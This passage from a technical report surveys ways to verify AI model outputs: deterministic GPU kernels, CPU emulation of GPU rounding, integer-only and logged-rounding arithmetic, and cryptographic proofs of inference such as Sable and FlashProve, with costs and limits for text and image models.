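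**LLM-42** avoids most of the slowdown by generating text with the ordinary fast kernels and then replaying it in a fixed way. Suppose the text so far ends in "stood", and the fast kernels continue with "on the cliff". The system feeds "stood on the cliff" through the model in a single pass, which gives its own choice for the token after each word:

| Token fed in | Fast choice for the next token | Replay's choice |
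|---|---|---|
| stood | on | on |
| on | the | the |
| the | cliff | rock |
| cliff | – | above |

The system keeps "on the", replaces "cliff" with "rock", discards "above" because it followed the wrong word, and continues from "rock". Each replay produces at least one final token, so the text always advances.

The replay always processes the same number of tokens, padding with dummy tokens if necessary, so its kernels add numbers in the same order every time. Its stored results also replace those from the fast kernels, whose rounding differences could otherwise change later tokens even if the current ones matched.

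Longer replays use the GPU more efficiently but waste more work, because one mismatch discards everything after it. Gond and colleagues had to recompute 6.8% of tokens with 32 tokens per replay, and 46% with 256. LLM-42 therefore replays short stretches from several requests together. In the test where one request out of 11 had to be deterministic, it generated 911 tokens a second, close to the 931 of ordinary inference. When every request had to be deterministic, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

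The team tested speed only on Llama 3.1 8B, but also checked that the method gave repeatable text with three Qwen models. The prototype briefly pauses all requests during a replay, can't reuse stored results when prompts share a beginning, and doesn't work with speculative decoding.

Gond and colleagues wanted repeatable answers within one service, not evidence for an outsider who doesn't trust it. In principle, a verifier with the same type of GPU could process the prompt and then run only the fixed-size replays over the finished text, but they didn't test this. The method also suits text much better than diffusion. A latent keeps its rounding differences, so the replay would reject nearly every step with most image models.

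**EigenAI**, a service that settles disputes through the Ethereum blockchain, keeps the hardware and software the same between runs. Each request specifies the GPU type, driver version and digest of a container, which packages the complete software environment. The matrix kernels add partial sums in a fixed tree order and avoid atomic addition.

*EigenAI* reports a test of 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines, in which the digests of the prompts, logits and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs. The outputs also stayed the same when the batch size varied by 20% or other work ran on the GPUs. No outputs matched between an A100 and an H100. The special kernels took 2–4% longer than NVIDIA's, and the complete system took 1.8% longer, with eight requests in a batch. EigenAI is based on llama.cpp, a compact program for running language models, and the comparison didn't include a serving program such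 as SGLang. We therefore can't tell from the 1.8% how much speed a large provider would lose by switching to EigenAI.

### Identical results on different GPUs

Two GPUs can give identical sums if they add in the same order and round each operation in the same way. The ordinary arithmetic units on NVIDIA's GPUs follow the usual standard for FP32 addition and multiplication, so the same inputs give the same bits on every generation. Tensor cores don't guarantee this, so methods that work across GPU types avoid them and run much slower.

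**RepOps**, the library of reproducible operations in Verde, comes from Gensyn, the company behind the REE receipts. It multiplies matrices A and B like this:

```
for each row i:              # in any order
    for each column j:       # in any order
        sum = 0
        for k = 1 to K:      # always in this order
            sum = sum + A[i,k] × B[k,j]
        C[i,j] = sum
```

Different cores can compute different entries of the result at the same time, but each core adds the products for an entry in order, from first to last. RepOps also uses its own versions of functions such as exponentials and cosines instead of the GPU's built-in approximations.

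Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch's usual FP32 operations. With RepOps, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 58% longer to run on an A100 and 218% longer on a T4, an older GPU with less memory. An 8-billion-parameter model took 98% longer on an A100. The overhead is smaller for large matrices, which have enough separate entries to occupy all the cores. The paper's introduction gives an overhead below 30% for such matrices, but its measurements show about 35% on a T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090.

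These benchmarks measure speed, not how often results matched across GPUs. RepOps also works only in FP32 and on a single GPU, while providers usually run large models in 16 bits or fewer and often on several GPUs.

**ReproFuse**, from Cooper and colleagues, reduces the memory traffic. It stores the weights in BF16, converts them to FP32 only when they reach the arithmetic units, and then multiplies and adds in a fixed order. For speed, it splits long sums into parts, then adds the parts from first to last. The number of parts depends only on the length of the sum, so an A100, an L40S and an H100 all make the same split. A rule that fits the number of parts to each GPU's cores would give 2 parts on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100 for the same matrices.

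Adding the parts in a fixed order does not slow the computation. In repeated tests on one GPU, it gave the same result every time and was 4.2% faster in the median case than atomic addition, which usually gave 50 different results in 50 runs. The slowdown comes from avoiding tensor cores. ReproFuse's kernels took 2.4 times as long as tensor cores in TF32 for shapes typical of text generation, and 5.6 times as long for shapes typical of reading a prompt.

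Cooper and colleagues tested three language models on four sets of problems, using greedy decoding on an A100, an L40S and an H100. With ordinary BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. LayerCast, an earlier method from Yuan and colleagues that computes in FP32 but doesn't fix the order, reduced that share to at most 0.51%. ReproFuse reduced it to zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set, and in the remaining combination one problem differed. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

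More precision alone can't guarantee a match. Rounding error can change a token when the leading candidates are nearly tied, and the share of tokens at risk is roughly proportional to the size of the error. Ten times the precision therefore still leaves about a tenth as many changed tokens.

The texts matched even though the underlying numbers often differed, which matters for embeddings and pictures. ReproFuse fixes the order only in the linear layers, where the model multiplies by its weights, and leaves attention and normalization to the usual kernels. The gap between the two highest logits was bit-identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% between either of them and the H100. These differences almost never changed a token, but an exact comparison of embeddings or latents between an A100 and an H100 would usually fail unless attention and normalization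 also used a fixed order.

### Reproducing a GPU's rounding on a CPU

A verifier without the provider's GPU can imitate it in software. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces each rounding decision of an NVIDIA GPU. The provider can keep using its fast kernels, but it has to record the batch size at each pass and the other conditions that affect rounding.

The emulator has to copy several layers of behaviour:

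- It lines up groups of products and cuts off the same low bits as the tensor cores.
- It looks up exponentials in a 4 GB table that lists the GPU's result for every possible 32-bit input.
- It follows the kernel's order of addition and rounds to BF16 wherever the GPU does.
- It imitates the compiler, which sometimes merges a multiplication and an addition so that they round once instead of twice.

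Emulating the GPU also requires knowing which kernel it used. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library, chooses a kernel, and so built a catalogue by querying the library for each matrix shape. On an L40, the emulator matched an open NVIDIA library exactly, but an ordinary run differed from the emulator in 71% of the values of one matrix product because cuBLAS had used another kernel. Most of the differences were only one or two units in the last place.

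The main tests covered single blocks of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers. With the open library, the emulator reproduced every value in the feed-forward block on an A100, L40, L40S and H100. On the A100, it also matched all 71 million values checked in an attention block with a 4,000-token text, and it matched the complete model with texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

With cuBLAS, the emulator matched the A100 and L40S at every tested length. On the H100 it failed for a 100-token text, where 37.9% of the values in one matrix product differed. For short texts, cuBLAS sometimes uses a closed family of kernels called nvjet, whose order of addition the emulator doesn't implement.

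In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced tensor-core multiplication on a CPU. They ran the cores on numbers chosen to reveal how they order additions and round results, then wrote simulators for three generations of NVIDIA GPU. The simulators matched the hardware on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication, so it can't yet re-run a complete model.

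Emulation is slow, and estimates of how slow vary widely. Cankaya considers a daily sample of 3,200 answers, each with 6,000 tokens including the prompt, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. By operation count alone, re-running this sample would occupy about three large server CPUs. Cankaya expects the emulation overhead to multiply that by at least ten, to 30 or more. For a much larger sample of longer texts, Cankaya estimates about 275 CPUs before the overhead, which seems to assume that the CPUs always run at peak speed. At the 60% of peak that Cankaya assumes elsewhere, that sample would take about 460 CPUs, or 4,600 with a tenfold overhead.

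Hawkeye's measured speed is far below what Cankaya assumes. On an Apple M4 Pro, a processor for laptops and small desktops, Hawkeye took around 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which requires about 137 billion operations. At that speed, Cankaya's smaller daily sample would occupy about 16,000 such processors. A picture that took 10^15 operations would take about 100 hours on one of them, compared with ten minutes on a server CPU under Cankaya's assumptions. Badash and colleagues hadn't optimized their program, so an optimized version could be much faster, but Cankaya's tenfold allowance is only an assumption.

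Neither emulator covers the convolutions in many image models, which Badash and colleagues expect to require further reverse engineering.

### Changing the arithmetic

**Integer-only inference** avoids the problem of order because integer addition doesn't round: 256 + 1 + 1 is 258 in any order. The total only has to stay within range. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total can hold at least 131,071 of them, which is more than most sums in a model contain.

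A model also has to rescale values, normalize them and compute exponentials. An integer-only version does all of this with whole-number formulas or fixed tables, and every machine must use the same ones. Many models labeled 8-bit or 4-bit store integers but convert them to floating point during the computation, so the order of operations matters again. EigenAI relies partly on 4-bit and 5-bit kernels, and its outputs on an A100 never matched those on an H100.

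The evidence for integer arithmetic comes from small models, such as the embedding model on the Hailo chip and the image classifier on four ARM computers. It doesn't show how well or how fast a large image or video generator would work with integer arithmetic. An integer version is also a different model from the 16-bit original, and the provider would have to sell it as one.

**Logged rounding** makes two machines that compute slightly different numbers round them to the same value. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) designed it for checking how a company trained a model, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The company and the checker both compute in 64 bits and round to 32 after each layer. Differences between their GPUs usually affect only the extra bits, so rounding usually removes them.

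Rounding doesn't make the two results identical when they are on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, such as 0.1250001 and 0.1249999 when rounding to two decimals. If the provider has the larger number, it logs "up" and the verifier also rounds up, so both get 0.13.

The verifier can't copy every rounding direction, though. If the provider gets 0.1300001 and the verifier gets 0.1299999, both round to 0.13, but the provider rounds down and the verifier rounds up. A verifier that copied "down" would get 0.12. For values this close to a rounded number, the provider logs an instruction to ignore the direction.

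Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, and GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million parameters. Every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU gave identical weights. With their method, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The paper lists the time for higher-precision training as a further limitation, so the slowdown compared with ordinary FP32 training may be larger.

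Storing the logs is the other main burden. For ResNet-50, one training step on 64 images produced more than 450 million log entries, which took up 96 MB after compression. The auditor needed only about 25 of those entries. Rounding away a few more bits removed the need for any corrections in these tests, but nobody can tell in advance which entries will be needed, so the trainer still has to save them all.

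The log also gives the trainer a little room to cheat. A trainer that knows which GPU the auditor uses can find the values near a rounding boundary and choose which way to round each one. With *n* such values there are 2^*n* possible results, or about 34 million for *n* = 25. All of them come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer can't use this to insert any behaviour it likes. Srivastava and colleagues leave open what a determined trainer could achieve.

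Arun and colleagues object that rounding errors may not always stay within the extra bits. They also argue that their own approach suits low-precision models better, although RepOps supports only FP32 so far. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that logged rounding could also help with repeated text generation, but they didn't test this. The provider of a diffusion model would have to log every layer's output at each of perhaps 50 steps.

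### How the methods compare

| Method | Where the bits match | Slowdown | Models tested | Image, audio or video? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions | Same GPU type | Almost none | Many language models | Six image models, in repeated runs |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Same GPU type | 24–36% lower throughput in SGLang | Llama 3.1 8B | No |
| LLM-42 | Same GPU type | About 2% with one deterministic request in 11 | Llama 3.1 8B for speed, three Qwen models for repeatability | No |
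| EigenAI | Same GPU type | 1.8% | Text generation in llama.cpp | No |
| RepOps | Different GPU types, FP32 only | 58–218% for Llama models | DistilBERT, two Llama models | No |
| ReproFuse | Three GPU types, linear layers only | Kernels 2.4–5.6 times slower than TF32 | Three language models | No |
| CPU emulator | NVIDIA GPU and CPU | None for the provider, large for the verifier | Qwen3-4B | No |
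| Integer-only inference | Different chips, if all use the same integer rules | Not measured for large models | Small embedding model and classifier | Image classifier only |
| Logged rounding | Three GPU types | 1.2–1.4 times for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor | GPT-2, ResNet-50 | Image classifier only |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because each study started from a different baseline. RepOps looks only moderately slow next to PyTorch in FP32, but most providers use 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, which is much faster. Badash and colleagues put the speedup from tensor cores at ten times or more for some calculations. Diffusion models would probably slow down more than text generators, because they process the whole latent at once, which resembles reading a long prompt. ReproFuse was 5.6 times slower than tensor cores on calculations of that shape.

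For the lighthouse picture, the only approach with direct evidence is to re-run the generation on the same type of GPU with the same software and batch size. This doesn't require the provider to slow down its service, but the verifier needs access to that type of GPU.

### Speed, updates and closed software

Newer reports suggest that exact re-runs on one type of GPU can add little overhead. Cankaya cites DeepSeek's April 2026 technical report on its V4 models, which describes deterministic and batch-invariant kernels for a large mixture-of-experts model. The report claims minimal overhead for the full set of kernels and negligible overhead for generating text. EigenAI's 1.8% overhead is also small.

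These claims are compatible with the losses of 24–36% in SGLang. Gond and colleagues explain that the slow matrix kernel in their test didn't split long sums or use several newer features of the H100. Much of the loss may therefore come from kernels that were not yet optimized. But they also point out that someone has to write a second set of kernels and maintain it as models and hardware change. A company that designs its own models and kernels can do this more easily than a small provider. The low figures also don't apply to methods that work across GPU types, which still have to avoid or imitate tensor cores.

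Nearly all of this work depends on NVIDIA chips. ReproFuse's approach should work on any chip with standard FP32 arithmetic, but Cooper and colleagues say that getting identical results on different manufacturers' chips is an open problem. Cankaya expects emulation to work for AMD's GPUs too, because other researchers have already studied how they round, but hasn't built an emulator for them. For now, a provider that buys chips from several companies needs a separate group of verifiers for each type of chip. An auditor who wants to re-run a two-year-old job also needs a working GPU of the right type, or an emulator for it.

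A software update can make an exact comparison fail even when no one has cheated. The change from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 would have made every check between the two versions fail, and Gensyn's REE had the same problem with its own updates. The provider therefore has to keep old versions, including those with security faults, available for as long as customers can challenge a result. Emulators also need updating, because PyTorch has changed the order of addition in its normalization step between versions, and Cankaya's emulator copies one release of the attention code.

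A verifier can re-run closed kernels on the same GPU, but an emulator has to reconstruct their order of addition from tests, as the nvjet failure shows. *EigenAI* lists its system's remaining calls to NVIDIA's closed libraries as a risk and mentions a plan to replace them. Closed kernels may be a bigger problem for image models than for language models, because PyTorch normally runs convolutions on NVIDIA GPUs through cuDNN, another closed library.

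Exact comparison can also fail an honest provider because of a hardware fault in either machine. EigenAI's developers traced some differing outputs to faulty memory and solved the problem by turning on the GPU's error correction. A check with a tolerance would usually accept an output with a flipped low bit, but an exact check rejects it, so the verifier should repeat a failed job on a second machine before accusing the provider. If the two re-runs match each other but not the provider's output, the verifier can rule out a fault in its own machine, though the provider's machine may still have had one.

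## Cryptographic proofs in place of re-execution

A verifier needs the model's weights and usually a GPU to re-run a job, but needs neither to check a succinct proof of inference. The provider commits to the weights once, runs the model, and computes a proof that the output follows from those weights and the input. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor, even years later, when the provider's type of GPU may be hard to find. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights, so a company can use it and keep its model secret.

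### How a computation becomes a short proof

A proof system treats a run of the model as a long list of equations between numbers. Checking them one by one would take as much work as re-running the model, so the verifier checks many at once at a random point.

Most of the equations are dot products. Suppose the provider claims that (2, 3) · (4, 1) = 11. Each vector defines a straight line that has its first entry at *x* = 0 and its second at *x* = 1:

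*a*(*x*) = 2 + *x* and *b*(*x*) = 4 − 3*x*.

The product of the two lines is *g*(*x*) = 8 − 2*x* − 3*x*², and the dot product is *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 8 + 3 = 11. The provider sends *g*, and the verifier checks that this sum is 11. The verifier then picks a random *x*, say 5, and checks that *g*(5) = −77 matches *a*(5) · *b*(5) = 7 × (−11). A provider that claimed 12 would have to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. If the verifier picks *x* from a huge range, the false claim will almost certainly fail.

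This method, called sumcheck, takes 12 rounds for vectors with 4,096 entries, and each round halves their length. The verifier needs only one value from each line, not the whole vectors. If *b* holds weights, the provider opens *b*(5) from its commitment. If *a* came from an earlier layer, *a*(5) becomes the next claim to check, so the proof works backwards from the output to the prompt.

Sumcheck also catches small changes. If the provider changes the 3 in the first vector to a 4, the line becomes 2 + 2*x*, which differs from the original everywhere except at *x* = 0. A check at a random point will therefore almost always detect a single altered neuron, whereas the sampled path checks of Anchuri and colleagues would usually miss it.

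Exponentials and similar functions don't fit this pattern, so proof systems use tables of permitted inputs and outputs. *Sable* combines each pair the provider used into one number *a*ᵢ and checks, at a random *Z*, that

Σ 1 / (*Z* − *a*ᵢ) = Σ *m*(*v*) / (*Z* − *v*),

where *v* runs over the table's entries and *m*(*v*) counts how often the provider used each one. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match.

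The provider usually derives the random points from a hash of everything it has sent so far, which is the Fiat–Shamir method again. It can't practically retry until the points are favourable, because a false proof in Sable passes with a probability of about 2^−103 per attempt. That figure takes into account a puzzle that the provider has to solve for each attempt.

### Why the numerical differences return

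The equations in these proofs use whole numbers modulo a large prime, and each must hold exactly. The result of a floating-point run depends on the kernel and the order of addition, so there is no single correct result. To prove a floating-point run, the provider would have to fix the order of every sum and prove how the machine aligned and rounded each number. vt-asaplab's *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision*, a research prototype, includes lookup tables for the standard floating-point format. Most systems instead replace the model with an integer version, in which the order of addition doesn't matter.

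An integer total larger than the prime wraps round, as a clock does after 12, so a wrong total can satisfy the same equation as the right one. Sable uses the prime 2,130,706,433 and keeps every quantity small enough that this can't happen. The lookup equation could similarly miss a false pair if a provider used it a number of times equal to the prime, because the terms would add up to zero. A proof for 4,096 tokens contains 108 billion lookups, so Sable splits them into 103 groups, each with fewer lookups than the prime.

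The integer version is often slightly less accurate than the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most probable token as the BF16 model at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia text, while an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version agrees at 95.5%. The difference was smaller on complete tasks, where accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and from 88.6% to 88.0% on school mathematics problems.

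A valid proof doesn't show that the integer version of a model is accurate. In *Seal, Then Sample*, an early integer version of the small model TinyLlama kept only 12 bits for the values passed between layers, and it produced nonsense. A proof for that version would still have been valid. Keeping about 24 bits fixed the problem, and the new version agreed with its floating-point reference at about 85% of positions. A customer therefore needs accuracy tests of the integer version as well as the proof.

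### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving the output of large language models. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), such proofs can expose a swapped model or tampered text, and could also help verify that companies comply with requirements on the pace of AI development.

The test model was a public 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so the proof only has to cover the roughly 17 billion parameters that each token uses. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports figures from the project's performance guide. One H100 proved a batch of 24 requests in about 221 seconds, or 111 tokens a second. It proved a single request at 17 tokens a second, or about a minute for the maximum length of 1,024 tokens.

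Each proof is 18.78 MB. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that checking a proof took 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on a single thread. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running an 8-bit version of the model with vLLM on eight H100s, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

Re-execution therefore takes less total computing than a proof unless dozens of people want to check the same output. A provider could also prove only a random sample. Proving 300 of every million similar requests would add 2–3% to its GPU time.

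The rate of 111 tokens a second counts all the text that the model processes. According to *Sable*, each proof by default checks only one output token, the greedy choice at the end of the text. The batch of 24 therefore takes 221 seconds to prove 24 output tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than greedy choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it doesn't detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

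FlashProve also uses an integer version of the model, with tables for the functions that aren't sums or products. Its prime is about 2^64, which leaves far more room for large totals than Sable's. The integer version's greedy token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Anthropic's team did not test the integer version on complete tasks.

The proofs hide the weights as long as the provider uses each commitment for no more than 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. Making a new commitment takes about 39 minutes.

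The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. Pogorelec points out that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. A mistake in the fast verifier could still cause it to accept a false proof.

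### Proving a whole reply or a few layers

*Sable* proves every token of a reply, the random choices behind the tokens, and the rule for when to stop. *Seal, Then Sample* takes less work per request because it proves only some of the layers.

| | FlashProve | *Sable* | *Seal, Then Sample* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 4-bit | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 2 70B |
| Hardware | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 | CPU server with 2 TB of memory |
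| Proving time | 221 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 1,259 s for 5 of 163 parts |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB per request | 134.8 MiB | 4.34 MiB |
| Checking time | 17–21 s | 19 s | 46 s |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No | No |

Sable's proof took 50 times as long as running the integer model, and about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit version in SGLang. At public GPU prices, the proof would cost 6.4 cents. The provider also has to serve the integer version to customers, and with 32 requests at once, it generated text at 79% of the speed of the 8-bit version.

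Each proof also reveals a little of the committed data. The provider stores the weights in encoded columns, and a large column has 2^22 small blocks, of which each proof opens 153 at random. Anyone holding half of the blocks can reconstruct the column, which takes about

2^22 · ln 2 / 153 ≈ 19,000 proofs.

Sable therefore suits only models whose weights are already public. A second proof, showing that the first one passes the check, could hide the weights and shrink the file, but Sable's version of this technique, called recursion, is unfinished. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses recursion to produce constant-size proofs for an adapted DeepSeek model.

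Older systems were much slower. In 2024, zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token on its 32-billion-parameter model, although it runs on a newer GPU and doesn't hide the weights. Companies have started to sell such proofs. Attestable launched a system in August 2026 that handles up to 16,000 tokens and also converts matrix multiplications to integers, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

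In *Seal, Then Sample*, the provider commits to the values at every boundary between parts of the model. It then proves the first and last parts, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer, and a random selection of the others. In the test on a 70-billion-parameter model, it proved three of the 161 inner parts, so a single faulty part had a 1.9% chance of being selected. It would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of selecting the faulty part at least once.

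If a hash of the provider's commitment determines which parts are checked, the provider can again try new commitments until the check misses the fault. One attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2, so the verifier has to supply a random number after the provider commits.

These proofs also allow a small tolerance, because the equations for the normalization steps accept a range of results. Nobody has shown that every result in that range leads to the same output tokens. Sable's equations allow exactly one result at each step.

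### Proving that the difference is small

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that lets a provider keep its ordinary floating-point model. During normal service, the provider commits to the logits behind every choice the model makes, including its choice of experts. For an audited request, the provider proves how far those logits are from the ones a full-precision model would compute if it made the same choices.

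The auditor collects these distances over many requests. Rounding produces small distances with a stable pattern, substituting another model produces much larger ones, and running the model at lower precision spreads the distances out. If the test never flags an honest answer, auditing 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on 10% of requests, even if the test detects only 1% of the bad answers.

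The audit can also expose a provider that charges for hidden reasoning tokens it never generated. A customer can't detect this from the answer, which doesn't show how many hidden tokens came before it.

Guo and colleagues report that their system reduces throughput by about 1%. The slowdown appears to come from recording the logits during normal service, with the work of generating proofs spread over a very large number of requests. The method assumes that the provider cheats to save money, cheats on at least a tenth of requests, and can't tell which requests come from the auditor. It isn't designed to catch someone who alters a single answer, and changes no larger than the normal variation between honest runs would still pass.

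### Pictures, sound and video

Cryptographic work on media began with proofs about editing. *ZK-IMG* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) lets someone prove that a published picture is an edited version of an original without revealing the original. Its proofs don't cover how a model generated a picture.

*ZK-WAGON* (2025) applies proofs to image generators, including a diffusion model, but only to selected layers of quantized models. It ties the proof to the picture with a 512-bit average hash, a perceptual hash that could miss a small change, such as the lamp disappearing from a picture of a lighthouse. The hash also appears to be stored with the proof rather than established by it. If so, a provider with the signing key could attach a genuine proof to another picture.

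Wong and colleagues define a statement that covers a complete diffusion run, including the committed prompt, the random array for every step and the encrypted output. They propose it for a blockchain that rewards people for running models, and they test how steadily a simulated chain would produce blocks.

Diffusion models are slow to prove mainly because they run in many steps. A proof for text covers a whole reply with one pass through the network, while a diffusion model with 50 steps and guidance needs 100 passes. For a hypothetical image model with 10 billion parameters and 4,096 positions per picture, proving those 100 passes at Sable's speed on 4,096-token texts would take 33 to 47 minutes, compared with 20 to 28 seconds for a 4,096-token text on a model of the same size. This estimate leaves out the decoder. It also assumes that each position draws only on earlier ones, as in text,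 whereas image models usually connect every position to every other.

Several GPUs could prove different steps in parallel, just as they could re-run them, but only using a model with fewer steps would reduce the total work. *Chipmunk* (2025), a paper on faster diffusion models, notes that extra steps can improve quality even in models trained to use only one step.

The decoder adds less work for a picture than for a video. A decoder layer with 128 values per pixel produces 134 million values for a 1,024 by 1,024 picture and 4.1 billion for the five-second clip in the earlier storage example. If each value needed one lookup, 26 such layers would require about as many lookups as Sable's complete proof for 4,096 tokens.

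An image or video model would also need an integer version that still makes good pictures after dozens of steps. Speech and image models that generate codes are closer to what the text systems handle. Sable's method could in principle cover the choice of each code, including the random sampling, but the decoder would need a separate proof.
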